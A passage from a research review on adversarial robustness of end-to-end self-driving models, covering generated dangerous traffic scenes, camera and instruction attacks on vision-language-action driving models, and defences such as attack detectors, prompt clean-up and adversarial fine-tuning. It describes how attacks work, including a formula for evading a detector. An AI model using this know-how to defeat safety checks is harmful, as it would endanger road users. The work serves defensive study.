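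The experiments again used the MetaDrive simulator and traffic recordings from Waymo. The policy received the positions and movements of nearby vehicles and the road layout, so it too did not have to recognise traffic in images.

### Rendering dangerous scenes for camera-based models

A camera-based model needs images rather than a list of vehicle positions. If an adversary changes lanes, every camera image that shows it has to change too, with the right perspective, lighting and shadows. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) produces such images for scenes from nuScenes.

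Challenger picks a random vehicle in a recorded scene. A diffusion model, which generates paths by gradually removing random noise, proposes a batch of paths for that vehicle. A simulation of the vehicle's motion turns them into paths it could follow, and a scoring function rewards those that come close to the camera car without touching it or leaving the road. For several rounds, Challenger adds a little noise to the best paths, removes the noise with the diffusion model and scores the results again. A second generative model then renders the scene with the chosen path as video from six cameras.

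Testing every candidate path on a real driving model would require a video for each one. Challenger avoids this by scoring paths on positions alone, without running a driving model, so it produces a fixed set of scenes that doesn't adapt to a particular model. Challenger also discards any scene in which the camera car would crash on its recorded path, so every remaining scene has a safe response.

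Xu and colleagues used the videos to test four end-to-end models. The table shows the average open-loop collision rate over three seconds. The middle column is a control, for which the same video generator rendered the original traffic.

| Model | Original video | Original traffic, re-rendered | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
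| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

UniAD's collision rate was about 14 times as high as on the original video, and VAD's was 27 times as high. The artificial images alone made little difference, so most of the increase came from the adversary. The human driver's recorded path was still safe in these scenes, so the models planned collisions that they could have avoided by driving as the human did.

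### A closed-loop test that adapts

Challenger's videos allow only open-loop tests. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a closed-loop platform. The MetaDrive simulator moves the vehicles, an image generator draws what the cameras would see, the model under test plans a path, and the car follows that path to the next time step.

The model drives through each scene twice. The first time, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and the platform stores the model's drive. Before the second run, DenseTNT proposes 32 paths for an adversary, and the platform scores each one by

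p · cʷ · e^(−vJ)

Here p is the path's probability in normal traffic, c is higher for earlier collisions with the stored drive, and J measures how jerky the movement is. The constants w and v weight danger and smoothness. The attack thus adapts to the model, much as CAT's does, but Geng and colleagues used it only for testing, not training.

Adversarial traffic cut the share of 500 recorded Waymo scenes that UniAD completed from 87% to 40%, and the share that VAD completed from 81% to 41%. UniAD's driving score fell from 0.68 to 0.36 and VAD's from 0.62 to 0.34.

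Geng and colleagues conclude that the adversary caused the failures, not the image quality. Both runs used generated images, which supports this conclusion. But UniAD detected objects much less well in generated images, scoring 18.5 on generated versions of nuScenes scenes, compared with 37.9 on the real photographs. A model that has trouble detecting a car will also have trouble avoiding it, so the test may exaggerate how badly these models would handle the same traffic with real cameras.

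### What rendering costs

Adaptive training for a camera-based model would need new images throughout training, because the camera views change with each new adversary and each change in the model's driving. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) trained two camera-based models, VaVAM and a version of TransFuser, in a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and give detailed timings in *OPTED*. Driving VaVAM through 32 scenes of 20 seconds each took 524 seconds on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Learning from those drives took about 20 seconds more, so 96% of the time went on rendering the scenes and running the model.

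This problem is much worse in reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts. OPTED avoids rendering images for most of these attempts by training two models. A "teacher" first learns by trial and error in a simulator without images, where it receives the map and the positions of all vehicles. A camera-based "student" then drives in the rendered simulator and learns to copy what the teacher would do in the same situation.

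Da Col and colleagues compared the two approaches in a test without rendering, where they could run both to completion. To reach 95% of the teacher's score, a student needed 6,800 episodes with OPTED and 6.2 million with direct reinforcement learning. At the rendering speed measured for VaVAM, 6,800 of these nine-second episodes would take the eight processors about 14 hours, and 6.2 million would take almost a year and a half. The teacher also needed 22 million episodes, but those took little computation. Its initial training took about a day on a single consumer graphics card.

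Training with rendered images took 17 hours for two passes through 1,669 scenes. It raised the scene score, which combines progress with the absence of serious failures, from 26.5% to 41.8% for the TransFuser model and from 3.9% to 37.1% for VaVAM. The scores rose largely because the models got better at staying on the road. The TransFuser model caused a collision in 23.4% of scenes after training, up from 10.2%, although it drove further before failing.

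OPTED adapts to the student by starting its training from situations the student's own driving has led to. But the other vehicles only replay recorded paths, so OPTED isn't adversarial training. An adversary like CAT's could train the teacher with little compute, because the teacher doesn't need images. The student would still need rendered examples of dangerous traffic to learn what it looks like. Da Col and colleagues did not test this combination.

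### Fine-tuning camera-based models on dangerous scenes

*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by editing a scene instead of generating a whole new video. A neural network turns the original camera images into a 3D model made of many small coloured blobs, called Gaussians, in about 22 seconds. It also labels each blob as road, vehicle or something else, to identify where a car could drive. RiskStage then inserts a 3D model of a new vehicle, renders the result for all six cameras and corrects the lighting only in frames where the new vehicle visibly changes the picture.

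RiskStage defines a useful scene in almost the opposite way to Challenger. The camera car must crash if it follows its recorded path, but it must have at least one way to avoid the crash. The method tries combinations of braking, accelerating and moving sideways, and checks whether each keeps the car on the road and away from all other traffic. The required acceleration may not exceed 9.43 m/s², a limit taken from a braking test. When the search for an attack considered only the adversary, the method found no escape from 15% of the resulting conflicts. Considering the whole scene cut this to 1%.

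Since the recorded human path now leads to a crash, RiskStage computes a replacement from the possible escapes. It gives priority to keeping the decision consistent from one moment to the next, then to a wide gap and a gentle manoeuvre. A model can then learn by imitating the new path, without reinforcement learning.

On one consumer graphics card, RiskStage takes an average of 112 seconds per usable scene, compared with 1,247 for Challenger. For the 549 dangerous scenes in its training set, the totals are

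549 × 112 s ≈ 17 hours

549 × 1,247 s ≈ 190 hours

or less than a day against about eight days. RiskStage's attackers also move more plausibly. Only 3.3% of them exceed the acceleration limit at some point, compared with 41.9% of Challenger's.

The set is fixed, and RiskStage aims its attacks at the human's recorded path without checking where UniAD or VAD currently fails. Under a strict definition, training on the set is therefore closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training. Generating ten new sets during training would take about 170 hours on the same card at RiskStage's speed and 1,900 at Challenger's, not counting the time to run the driving model in each scene.

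Xie and colleagues fine-tuned UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive with different shares of this data. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on the original traffic, rendered in the same way. The table shows the open-loop collision rate within three seconds for the control and for the model fine-tuned only on the adversarial version of the dataset. That version still contains ordinary scenes where the method produced no usable attack.

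| Model | Adversarial test, control | Adversarial test, trained | Original test, control | Original test, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.3% | 16.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| VAD | 21.4% | 19.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| DiffusionDrive | 19.1% | 16.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

In the adversarial test, collisions fell by 12.1% for UniAD, 8.6% for VAD and 12.5% for DiffusionDrive. The training did no harm in ordinary traffic and may have helped. But about one in six plans from UniAD and DiffusionDrive still led to a collision, as did almost one in five from VAD. VAD's gain is also smaller when measured against the original model, which had a collision rate of 20.4%, because fine-tuning on ordinary scenes had made the control slightly worse.

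The benefit carried over unevenly to Challenger's scenes. DiffusionDrive's collision rate there fell from 5.0% to 4.1% and UniAD's from 12.7% to 11.3%, but VAD's hardly changed, going from 20.1% to 19.8%.

The results were less consistent in closed-loop driving. Xie and colleagues let the models drive in ten reconstructed nuScenes scenes and scored them from 0 to 1 for progress, safety and comfort. The columns show the share of training data from the adversarial version.

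| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| VAD | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.295 |

All three models drove best when 25% or 50% of their training data was adversarial, although their open-loop plans had the fewest collisions in dangerous scenes at 100%. At 75%, UniAD drove worse than the control. Its comfort score fell from 0.81 to 0.40, and it left the road more often. It may have learned to make evasive manoeuvres that ordinary traffic doesn't require. With only ten scenes and one training run per mixture, some of these differences could be due to chance, and the best proportion of dangerous scenes remains uncertain.

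## 2025–2026: Defences used in place of adversarial training

Most recent defences for end-to-end models leave the driving model unchanged or retrain only part of it. In this section, the adversary alters camera images or written instructions, and the other traffic behaves normally. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls adversarial training impractical for large vision-language models because it takes too much computation and lowers accuracy on clean images. The alternatives need less computation, but there is little evidence that they would stop an attacker who knew about them.

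### Camera attacks in closed-loop driving

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three simulated attacks on TransFuser and InterFuser, two models that combine cameras with LiDAR, while they drove in CARLA. The attacks changed only the camera images, and none needed access to the driving model. The first uses sound to disturb the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. The second uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured stripes. The third is digital and adds a faint pattern that object detectors mistake for extra objects. The table shows the driving score, out of 100, for the strongest version of each attack.

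| Attack | Frames attacked | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | All | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects | All | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Ghost objects | Every 4th | 21.6 | 35.0 |
| Ghost objects | Every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference | All | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Interference | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
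| Interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

The simulator ran at 20 frames per second, so blurring every 11th frame affected about two frames a second. That was enough to reduce TransFuser's score by almost two-thirds.

The results for interference are erratic, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to where the stripes happened to fall. Chance probably matters too, because all the tests used one route of 1,130 metres and the scores look like single runs. A score of 36, for example, is exactly what a car gets for finishing the route after hitting two other vehicles, since each collision multiplies the score by 0.6. The tests show that camera attacks can ruin closed-loop driving, but they don't provide enough evidence to rank the weaker attacks.

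Sahu and colleagues credit InterFuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which restricts its actions. Even without an attack, the controller made InterFuser so cautious that it ran out of time after 74% of the route, which explains how some attacked runs could score higher than the normal one.

### A detector that checks for consistency

Sahu and colleagues' defence, AD², is a separate network for detecting attacks and needs no access to the driving model. It uses the left, centre and right cameras, whose views overlap. In normal driving, the three views are consistent with one another and change little between frames, but attacks tend to disrupt this. A small convolutional network turns each image into 64 numbers. One transformer block compares the three views, and another compares the current frame with the previous one. The final layer labels the current images as normal or as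 one of the three attacks.

AD² correctly labelled all 4,450 test examples, which came from a different route from the one used in training. It takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics card, and a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds. CyberDet, an older detector with about 20 times as many parameters, was 98.1% accurate and took 0.26 milliseconds.

However, the test used the same three attacks as the training. Sahu and colleagues also tried methods that learn only what normal images look like, but these recognised only the blur and could not separate the other two attacks from clean images. AD² might therefore miss a new kind of attack. It raised no false alarms in 1,780 clean examples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or one every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second.

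An attacker who has the detector's parameters can include it in the attack, by looking for the perturbation that maximises

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · log P(normal | x + δ)

The first term is the driving model's loss, and the second rewards images that the detector labels as normal. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten earlier detection methods. Sahu and colleagues did not test such an attack. They argue that nobody could shape sound or interference precisely enough in real traffic. That is plausible for those two attacks but doesn't apply to the digital one.

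### Masking patches and adding words to the prompt

NutVLM protects vision-language models that answer questions about driving scenes. It classifies each image as clean, containing a patch, or covered in faint noise, and treats patches and noise differently.

To do this, a network reconstructs the image block by block, and NutVLM measures the error in each block. A patch concentrates the error in one place, while noise spreads it across the image. Peng and colleagues combine these signs into a score:

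C · (1 − H)^0.8

C is the share of the total error that lies in the largest connected region of badly reconstructed blocks, and H measures how evenly the error is spread, from 0 to 1. For example, a patch with C = 0.9 and H = 0.3 would score about 0.68, while noise with C = 0.2 and H = 0.98 would score about 0.009. Once NutVLM has flagged an image as attacked, it classifies the attack as a patch if the score is above 0.02.

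NutVLM covers patches with a grey mask. For noise, it uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to check how well the image matches the user's instruction. If they match poorly, a three-step gradient search finds extra words to add to the instruction. The result isn't normal language, and one example includes "remncar", "thisvideo" and a row of exclamation marks.

NutVLM worked much better against patches than against noise. The strongest patch attack lowered the score of Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving, from 55.6 to 50.9, and NutVLM raised it to 53.6. The strongest noise attack lowered a different score from 45.0 to 40.9, and NutVLM raised it only to 41.7. The 4.89% improvement in the abstract is the sum of the average gains for noise (1.06) and patches (3.83), and both averages include clean images. On attacked images alone, the gains are about 0.9 points for noise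 and 4.7 for patches. The detector classified 72% of images correctly.

These scores measure answers to questions about weather, traffic lights and road signs, so they don't show whether a car would drive more safely. The prompt search adds only about 0.1 seconds per image, but the model already takes more than two seconds, which is far too long to control a car directly.

Peng and colleagues call their main attack adaptive, but it was designed to attack driving models in general, not to defeat NutVLM. It comes from *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), published a year earlier. That paper also tested several defences, including image denoising and prompts that remind the model to consider overall safety. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) trains a defence prompt on both ordinary and difficult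 images.

Cleaning an image works only if the attack looks different from a normal scene. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) presents an attack on mapping modules that generates altered images with a model trained on real driving scenes, so the images contain no unusual noise for a filter to remove. Bouzidi and colleagues found with the GTRS planners that simple filters can also fail against ordinary perturbations.

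### Cleaning up written instructions

Vision-language-action models can also fail because of their text input. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning and plan a path. They changed the instruction's capitalisation, scrambled its words and added stray characters, much as faulty speech recognition or text processing might. They did not change the camera images.

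Repeated attempts on each of 195 recorded scenes changed the older model's reasoning in 83.6% of cases and made its path clearly worse in 33.6%. In closed-loop driving with one random corruption per step, the car strayed further from the correct path in 72% of 50 scenes.

Their defence converts the instruction to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and replaces misspelt words with the closest match from a short list. It needs no training and adds almost no delay. It reduced the success rate of attacks on the model's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%.

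Many attacks still succeed, and better reasoning may not mean better driving, because Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak link between changes in the reasoning and changes in the path. They also state that the clean-up does not cover adaptive attacks, changes to an instruction's meaning or altered images. An attacker who knew the word list could, for example, choose a misspelling that is closer to the wrong word.

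### Adversarial training of the visual encoder alone

A vision-language-action model has a visual encoder, which turns camera images into lists of numbers for the much larger language model. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, adversarially trained only this encoder. They used OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm. The training minimises

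½ · ‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + ½ · ‖E(x′) − E₀(x)‖²

where E is the encoder in training, E₀ the original encoder, x a clean image and x′ the same image with an adversarial patch. The first term keeps the output for clean images close to the original, so the rest of the model can stay as it is. The second teaches the encoder to produce nearly the same output when a patch is present. The patch covers about 5% of the image and keeps changing during training, with a fresh start every 1,000 steps. Neither term needs the correct action for the robot.

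The table shows the share of simulated tasks that the robot failed before and after this training. EDPA is the attack that supplied the training patches. UADA and UPA are older patch attacks designed to push the robot's actions away from the correct ones.

| Task group | No patch | Random patch | UADA | UPA | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9% | 34.8 → 19.4% | 98.9 → 65.4% | 99.1 → 46.6% | 100 → 39.4% |
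| Object | 12.0 → 17.3% | 39.2 → 16.0% | 92.5 → 58.8% | 92.1 → 43.9% | 100 → 58.6% |
| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8% | 37.9 → 23.0% | 98.6 → 91.6% | 98.9 → 68.3% | 100 → 73.9% |
| Long | 48.1 → 49.0% | 74.9 → 50.2% | 99.6 → 97.4% | 99.6 → 86.7% | 100 → 91.2% |

On average, the failure rate fell by 19.1 percentage points under UADA and 36.0 under UPA, although the training used neither attack. Xu and colleagues report that the rate rose by 1.6 points when there was no patch. This is a good trade-off, but the robot still failed most of its tasks under every attack, and the training hardly helped with long tasks. Xu and colleagues don't say in the main text whether the attacks targeted the retrained encoder or the original one. Patches made for the original would be an easier test of the defence.

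*VLAGuard* (2026) criticises this kind of training for preserving a scene's overall meaning but not the precise spatial detail a robot needs to grasp an object. The same could be true in driving, where the system has to locate nearby vehicles exactly.

No one seems to have published this kind of encoder training for a driving model. The closest work on attacks is *Elytra* (Neddo, Atindama and colleagues, 2025), which was motivated by the security of self-driving cars but tested on image classification. It leaves a large vision model's parameters fixed and trains small add-on modules, which engineers could install like software updates when someone discovers a new attack. The modules improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 24.09%.

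### Training on blurred and darkened images

In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained driving models on common image problems instead of attacks. Their benchmark covers ten families of vision-language-action models. In the main experiment, they trained a planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and darkened images and scored it from 0 to 100 in NAVSIM.

When trained on clean images alone, the planner scored an average of 2.20 points lower on blurred or dark test images. Mixed training cut this drop to 0.38 points and left the score on clean images unchanged at 86.8. It also helped with motion blur, but hardly at all with random noise or heavy image compression.

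Later training can undo some of this. Reinforcement learning raised the planner's score on clean images to 91.1, but the drop in its score on blurred and dark images grew from 0.38 to 0.84 points. The planner had learned to make more progress, but with a smaller safety margin on blurred images. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend building robustness before reinforcement learning. For their best model, DriveBase+, they also trained small add-on modules inside the vision-language model on the degraded images. It scored 91.3 on clean images and lost 0.31 points on blurred and dark ones, with no extra delay.

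None of these tests included an attack, and attacks can do far more damage. Blur and darkness lowered the existing models' scores by 1 to 7 points, while DERAIL lowered DiffusionDrive's NAVSIM score by the equivalent of 54 points.

A model may also cope with poor images by ignoring useful information. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) trained a robot model on images with varied lighting, and the model seemed to resist a spotlight attack in simulation. Real-world tests showed that it had learned to ignore colour. A driving model with the same fault might misread traffic lights. Fu and colleagues checked for a similar problem by replacing the camera images with plain grey, and found that DriveBase+ relied on its camera more than a comparable model without the add-on training.

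### Comparing the options

The table compares these defences with MA2T, which adversarially trains every module of the driving model.

| Defence | Preparation | Added delay | Effect on clean inputs | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD² | Train a small separate network | 0.16 ms | No false alarms in 1,780 examples | Not tested |
| NutVLM | No retraining of the driving model | About 0.1 s for the prompt search | Score up 1.8 points | Not tested |
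| Text clean-up | Write a word list | Almost none | – | Not covered |
| Encoder training (robot arm) | Retrain the visual encoder | None | Failures up 1.6 points | Unclear |
| Training on blur and darkness | Add degraded images to the training data | None | No loss | No attacks tested |
| MA2T on UniAD | 24 to 80 processor-days | None | Planning error up 19% | Tested, but only with a similar goal |

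*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* favours defences that run while the model is in use, because they need less computation than retraining. *VLAGuard* argues that such defences are often too slow for a robot that must react many times a second. These claims can both be true, because retraining takes a lot of computation once, while a filter or detector adds some delay to every frame. AD² shows that this delay can be tiny, but AdROD's ten detectors slowed a vehicle computer to about five frames per second.

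Some newer work does test defences against attackers who know about them. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares a robot's camera image with the measured position of its joints, and its tests include adaptive attacks. A car could compare its camera images with LiDAR data in a similar way, although attackers have already fooled detectors that combine the two.

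A detector also has to trigger a safe response. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller that parks the car, but they left it to future work and never let AD² intervene in a drive. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.3 seconds and 16 metres to stop, and its camera input is unreliable while it brakes. Each false alarm would cause an unnecessary stop, and an attacker could set off the alarm to halt the car in traffic. *Argus* (2025) presents a system for end-to-end models that both detects hazards and acts to avoid them.

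A retrained model needs no alarm or backup controller because it keeps driving during an attack. But it gives no warning when an attack is too strong for it, so the car could still benefit from a detector.

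## Why end-to-end driving has received so few methods

Researchers have published several ways to train simulated driving policies against dangerous traffic, and a few ways to train steering networks on altered images. Large camera-based models such as UniAD are rarely trained against either. This is largely because adversarial training makes models drive worse when there is no attack, retraining is expensive, and there are few defences in driving security generally. There is less evidence that conflict between the modules' objectives is a cause.

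### Methods by definition

The table counts published studies that trained a driving model, or a module of one, on inputs or traffic meant to make it fail. The figures are minimums because a literature search can miss papers.

| Model | What the adversary alters | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D object detectors | Sensor data | 7 | BAFT, DART3D, INTACT |
| Trajectory predictors | Recorded paths | 3 | RobustTraj, SSAT |
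| Steering and navigation networks | Sensor data, mostly camera images | 4 | Deng and colleagues |
| Planning-oriented models | Camera images and internal data | 1 | MA2T |
| Vision-language-action models for driving | Camera images or instructions | 0 | – |
| Policies that receive simulated measurements | Traffic | 8 | CAT, SAGE, AlignADV |
| Camera-based end-to-end models | Traffic | 1 | RiskStage |

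Trajectory predictors have no more methods than steering networks, so the gap mainly separates planning-oriented models from detectors.

The eight traffic studies include *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses three training stages. First, a driving policy learns to drive among rule-based cars. Next, an adversary learns to lower that policy's reward. Finally, a new policy learns to drive among such adversaries. The adversary stops learning before the last stage, so it can't adapt to the new policy. If we count only adversaries that keep adapting, as the min-max formula requires, about five of the eight studies remain. The count for camera-based models falls to zero, because RiskStage uses a fixed set of scenes.

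The most systematic published count, *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), is older. It covers 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars, mainly from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 48 presented new attacks and eight presented defences. More than 86% of the work concerned perception. Four papers attacked end-to-end driving models, but none defended them, and no paper studied prediction or planning. Only one defence used adversarial training, and it protected a camera-based object detector.

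Shen and colleagues left out studies that altered pixels digitally without showing how an attacker could do so on a real car. Their list of defences also omits the retraining experiments of Deng and colleagues. Their count therefore understates how much adversarial training existed by 2021, but the focus on perception is clear. In 2026, Sahu and colleagues still wrote that most attack research targeted modular systems.

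### MA2T's claim to be first

Zhang and colleagues write in both the abstract and the introduction of the MA2T paper that no earlier study had focused on adversarial training for end-to-end driving models.

This claim is hard to defend. The paper describes end-to-end models as mapping sensor data directly to driving actions, which a steering network also does. Deng and colleagues retrained steering networks on adversarial examples in 2020. Lechner, Amini and colleagues used the full min-max procedure in 2022 and tested the results in closed-loop driving. Camara's *Using Adversarial Defense Methods* (2022) also applied adversarial defences to driving systems controlled by neural networks. CAT had "end-to-end driving" in its title a year before MA2T, although its policy received no camera images.

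MA2T may well be the first adversarial training method for end-to-end models with separate perception, prediction and planning modules, such as UniAD and VAD. The paper's formal definition requires these modules, and the evidence supports this narrower claim better than a claim to be first for all end-to-end driving.

### Few defences of any kind

In the survey by Shen and colleagues, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by six to one, and one in eight defences used adversarial training. Those rates imply one adversarial training method for every 48 attack papers. Far fewer than 48 attacks on planning-oriented models appear to have been published, so one method for these models is at least as many as the rates predict. The comparison is rough because the survey left out most work on digital noise, where researchers use adversarial training most often.

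Planning-oriented models are also recent. UniAD became prominent in 2023, and the first method, MA2T, followed in September 2024. That was not an unusually long gap, since Deng and colleagues published their steering experiments four years after PilotNet appeared in 2016. The lack of successors to MA2T is more striking, because CAT had at least three in the three years after it appeared. Researchers have continued to publish attacks on end-to-end models without retraining the models to resist them.

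Security researchers once had little practical reason to study end-to-end models. In 2022, Shen and colleagues noted that companies mostly used modular systems, which are easier to debug, interpret and combine with fixed safety rules, and used end-to-end designs only for demonstrations. This may explain why there were few early studies, but it describes the field before UniAD.

Keeping a model secret also takes less work than retraining it. Deng and colleagues recommended secrecy because their attacks rarely succeeded without access to the model. However, secrecy does not protect against an attacker who obtains the model, or against dangerous traffic.

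### Do the modules' objectives conflict?

Zhang and colleagues argue that end-to-end models are hard to train adversarially because their modules have different objectives. Results from research on networks that perform several tasks are mixed.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argue that extra tasks make a network harder to attack. An attacker who wants to disturb every task follows the gradient of the average loss. The gradients of the individual tasks usually point in different directions, so they partly cancel out. If there are M tasks and every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, the network's vulnerability is proportional to

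√( (1 + (M − 1) · ρ) / M )

Vulnerability here means how much a small perturbation can change the average loss. With five unrelated tasks, it is 45% of its value for a single task. It rises to 77% if the tasks have a correlation of 0.5, and with a correlation of 1 the extra tasks give no protection.

This result doesn't cover an attacker who wants only the plan to fail. For attacks on a single task, Mao and colleagues relied on experiments, training 110 networks on pairs of tasks using photographs of indoor scenes. In 90 of them, the second task made the main task more robust to PGD, and the average improvement across the networks was about 10%.

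They also combined several tasks with adversarial training on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The networks labelled each pixel by category, estimated depth or reconstructed the image. Networks adversarially trained on several tasks were more accurate on both clean and attacked images than those adversarially trained on one, and their labelling score under attack was up to 2.4 points higher.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) tested 935 combinations of tasks to see whether learning extra tasks makes a model more robust. Extra tasks helped against perturbations with an ℓ2 limit, but not reliably under an ℓ∞ limit, which most of the driving studies use, or at budgets above 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale. When the attack targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task models built on two larger networks were more vulnerable than their single-task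 counterparts.

They conclude that the choice of tasks matters more than the number. Adding an easily attacked task can weaken the whole network, and labelling every pixel was often easy to attack. UniAD's extra modules could therefore help or harm it, depending on how easily an attacker can disturb each one.

Ghamizi and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights of the task losses makes a network more robust, an idea MA2T also uses. In one network that estimated depth and labelled pixels, PGD raised the depth error by 574% with equal weights and by 125% with tuned weights. Auto-PGD, a stronger version that adjusts its step size, raised the error by 1,717% with equal weights and by 1,827% with tuned weights. The tuned weights made the network harder to attack with ordinary PGD but did not make it robust.

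MA2T's gains for UniAD are probably not the same illusion, because the method also trains on adversarial noise. With MA2T, UniAD's planning error fell from 2.55 to 1.78 metres under AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that includes Auto-PGD. In a separate test, removing MA2T's adaptive weights raised the error by only 8 centimetres.

Two results in the MA2T paper suggest that conflict between modules is a limited problem. Four standard forms of adversarial training, which don't treat the modules separately, reduced UniAD's error under PGD from 2.43 metres to between 1.99 and 2.28. Training on attacks that maximise the total loss also protected the plan better than training on attacks that maximise only the planning loss. If the modules' objectives conflicted strongly, training against the planning loss alone should have worked better.

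None of the general multi-task studies settles the question for UniAD, because their networks perform tasks in parallel on a shared encoder. UniAD's modules work largely in sequence, so an error in one module becomes part of the next module's input.

A shortage of ready-made methods may matter more than conflict. *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes adversarial research on multi-task models as scarce compared with work on single tasks. Researchers could protect a detector with PGD training taken almost unchanged from image classification, but they had no equally established method for a chain of modules. General methods have since improved. *GAT* (2023) adds carefully chosen tasks to adversarial training and reports 56.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, higher than eight other adversarial training methods.

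### The cost of retraining

Adversarial training of UniAD takes about a day per epoch on eight processors, and its original training runs for 20 epochs. Adversarial training from the start would therefore take

20 days × 8 processors = 160 processor-days

MA2T runs five attack steps on each batch before the update, so each batch takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary one. By that estimate, ordinary training would take about 27 processor-days on the same machines.

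Fine-tuning an existing model costs much less. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, UniAD's planning error under PGD changed as follows:

| Epochs of adversarial training | Processor-days | Planning error under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.43 m |
| 1 | 8 | 2.11 m |
| 2 | 16 | 2.07 m |
| 3 | 24 | 1.72 m |
| 4 | 32 | 1.69 m |
| 5 | 40 | 1.68 m |

The first three epochs gave about 95% of the improvement seen after five. A company that develops self-driving cars could easily afford 24 processor-days, but for a university group it is a considerable expense, especially since research requires many runs. The MA2T paper reports 20 repeated experiments for each of 11 ways of placing noise in the model. If each repeat was a full three-epoch run, the experiments would have taken

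11 × 20 × 3 days = 660 days

on the eight processors. The researchers must have used more machines or shorter runs, or repeated only part of the process.

Studying attacks takes much less computation than adversarial training. A researcher can download a trained model and compute perturbations for a few hundred scenes without updating its parameters. This helps to explain why attacks on end-to-end models outnumber attempts to train against them. Training camera-based models against adversarial traffic takes even more computation because the scenes must be rendered. Computation is a weaker explanation for steering networks, which are small and quick to train but also have few adversarial training methods.

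### Worse driving without an attack

Training against optimised image attacks has usually made end-to-end models worse at ordinary driving. In the MA2T paper, the four standard methods raised UniAD's planning error on clean images by 28 to 35% and VAD's by 56 to 75%. The paper's own method raised UniAD's error by 19% and VAD's by 48%. The steering networks of Lechner, Amini and colleagues also drove worse after adversarial training.

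A developer has to accept this loss on every journey in return for protection against attacks that may never happen. The trade-off looks better in areas where more methods exist. Most LiDAR detectors lost only a few points of accuracy, and policies trained with CAT crashed less often even in recorded traffic.

In trajectory prediction, RobustTraj avoided most of the drop in accuracy on clean data that plain adversarial training had caused. Similar work on planning-oriented models might also reduce the drop, but poor early results can discourage researchers from trying it.

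### Planning error and the car's own speed

Planning error on nuScenes is a poor measure of whether a model can cope with altered images, because a planner can score well without using its cameras. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives no images. Its only inputs are the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a driving command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD, VAD and a simple rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed.

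They also changed the inputs of a version of VAD whose planner receives the car's own motion. The last column of the table gives the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, a measure that Li and colleagues introduced.

| Planner | Planning error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
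| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with the reported speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

Ego-MLP, which plans without camera images, had the lowest planning error. When VAD was given blank images, it could not detect any object or lane, yet its planning error rose by only 9 centimetres. Halving the speed reported to it raised the error more than eightfold. One reason speed mattered more than the images is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows the car driving straight, when its current speed and direction are often enough to predict where it will go.

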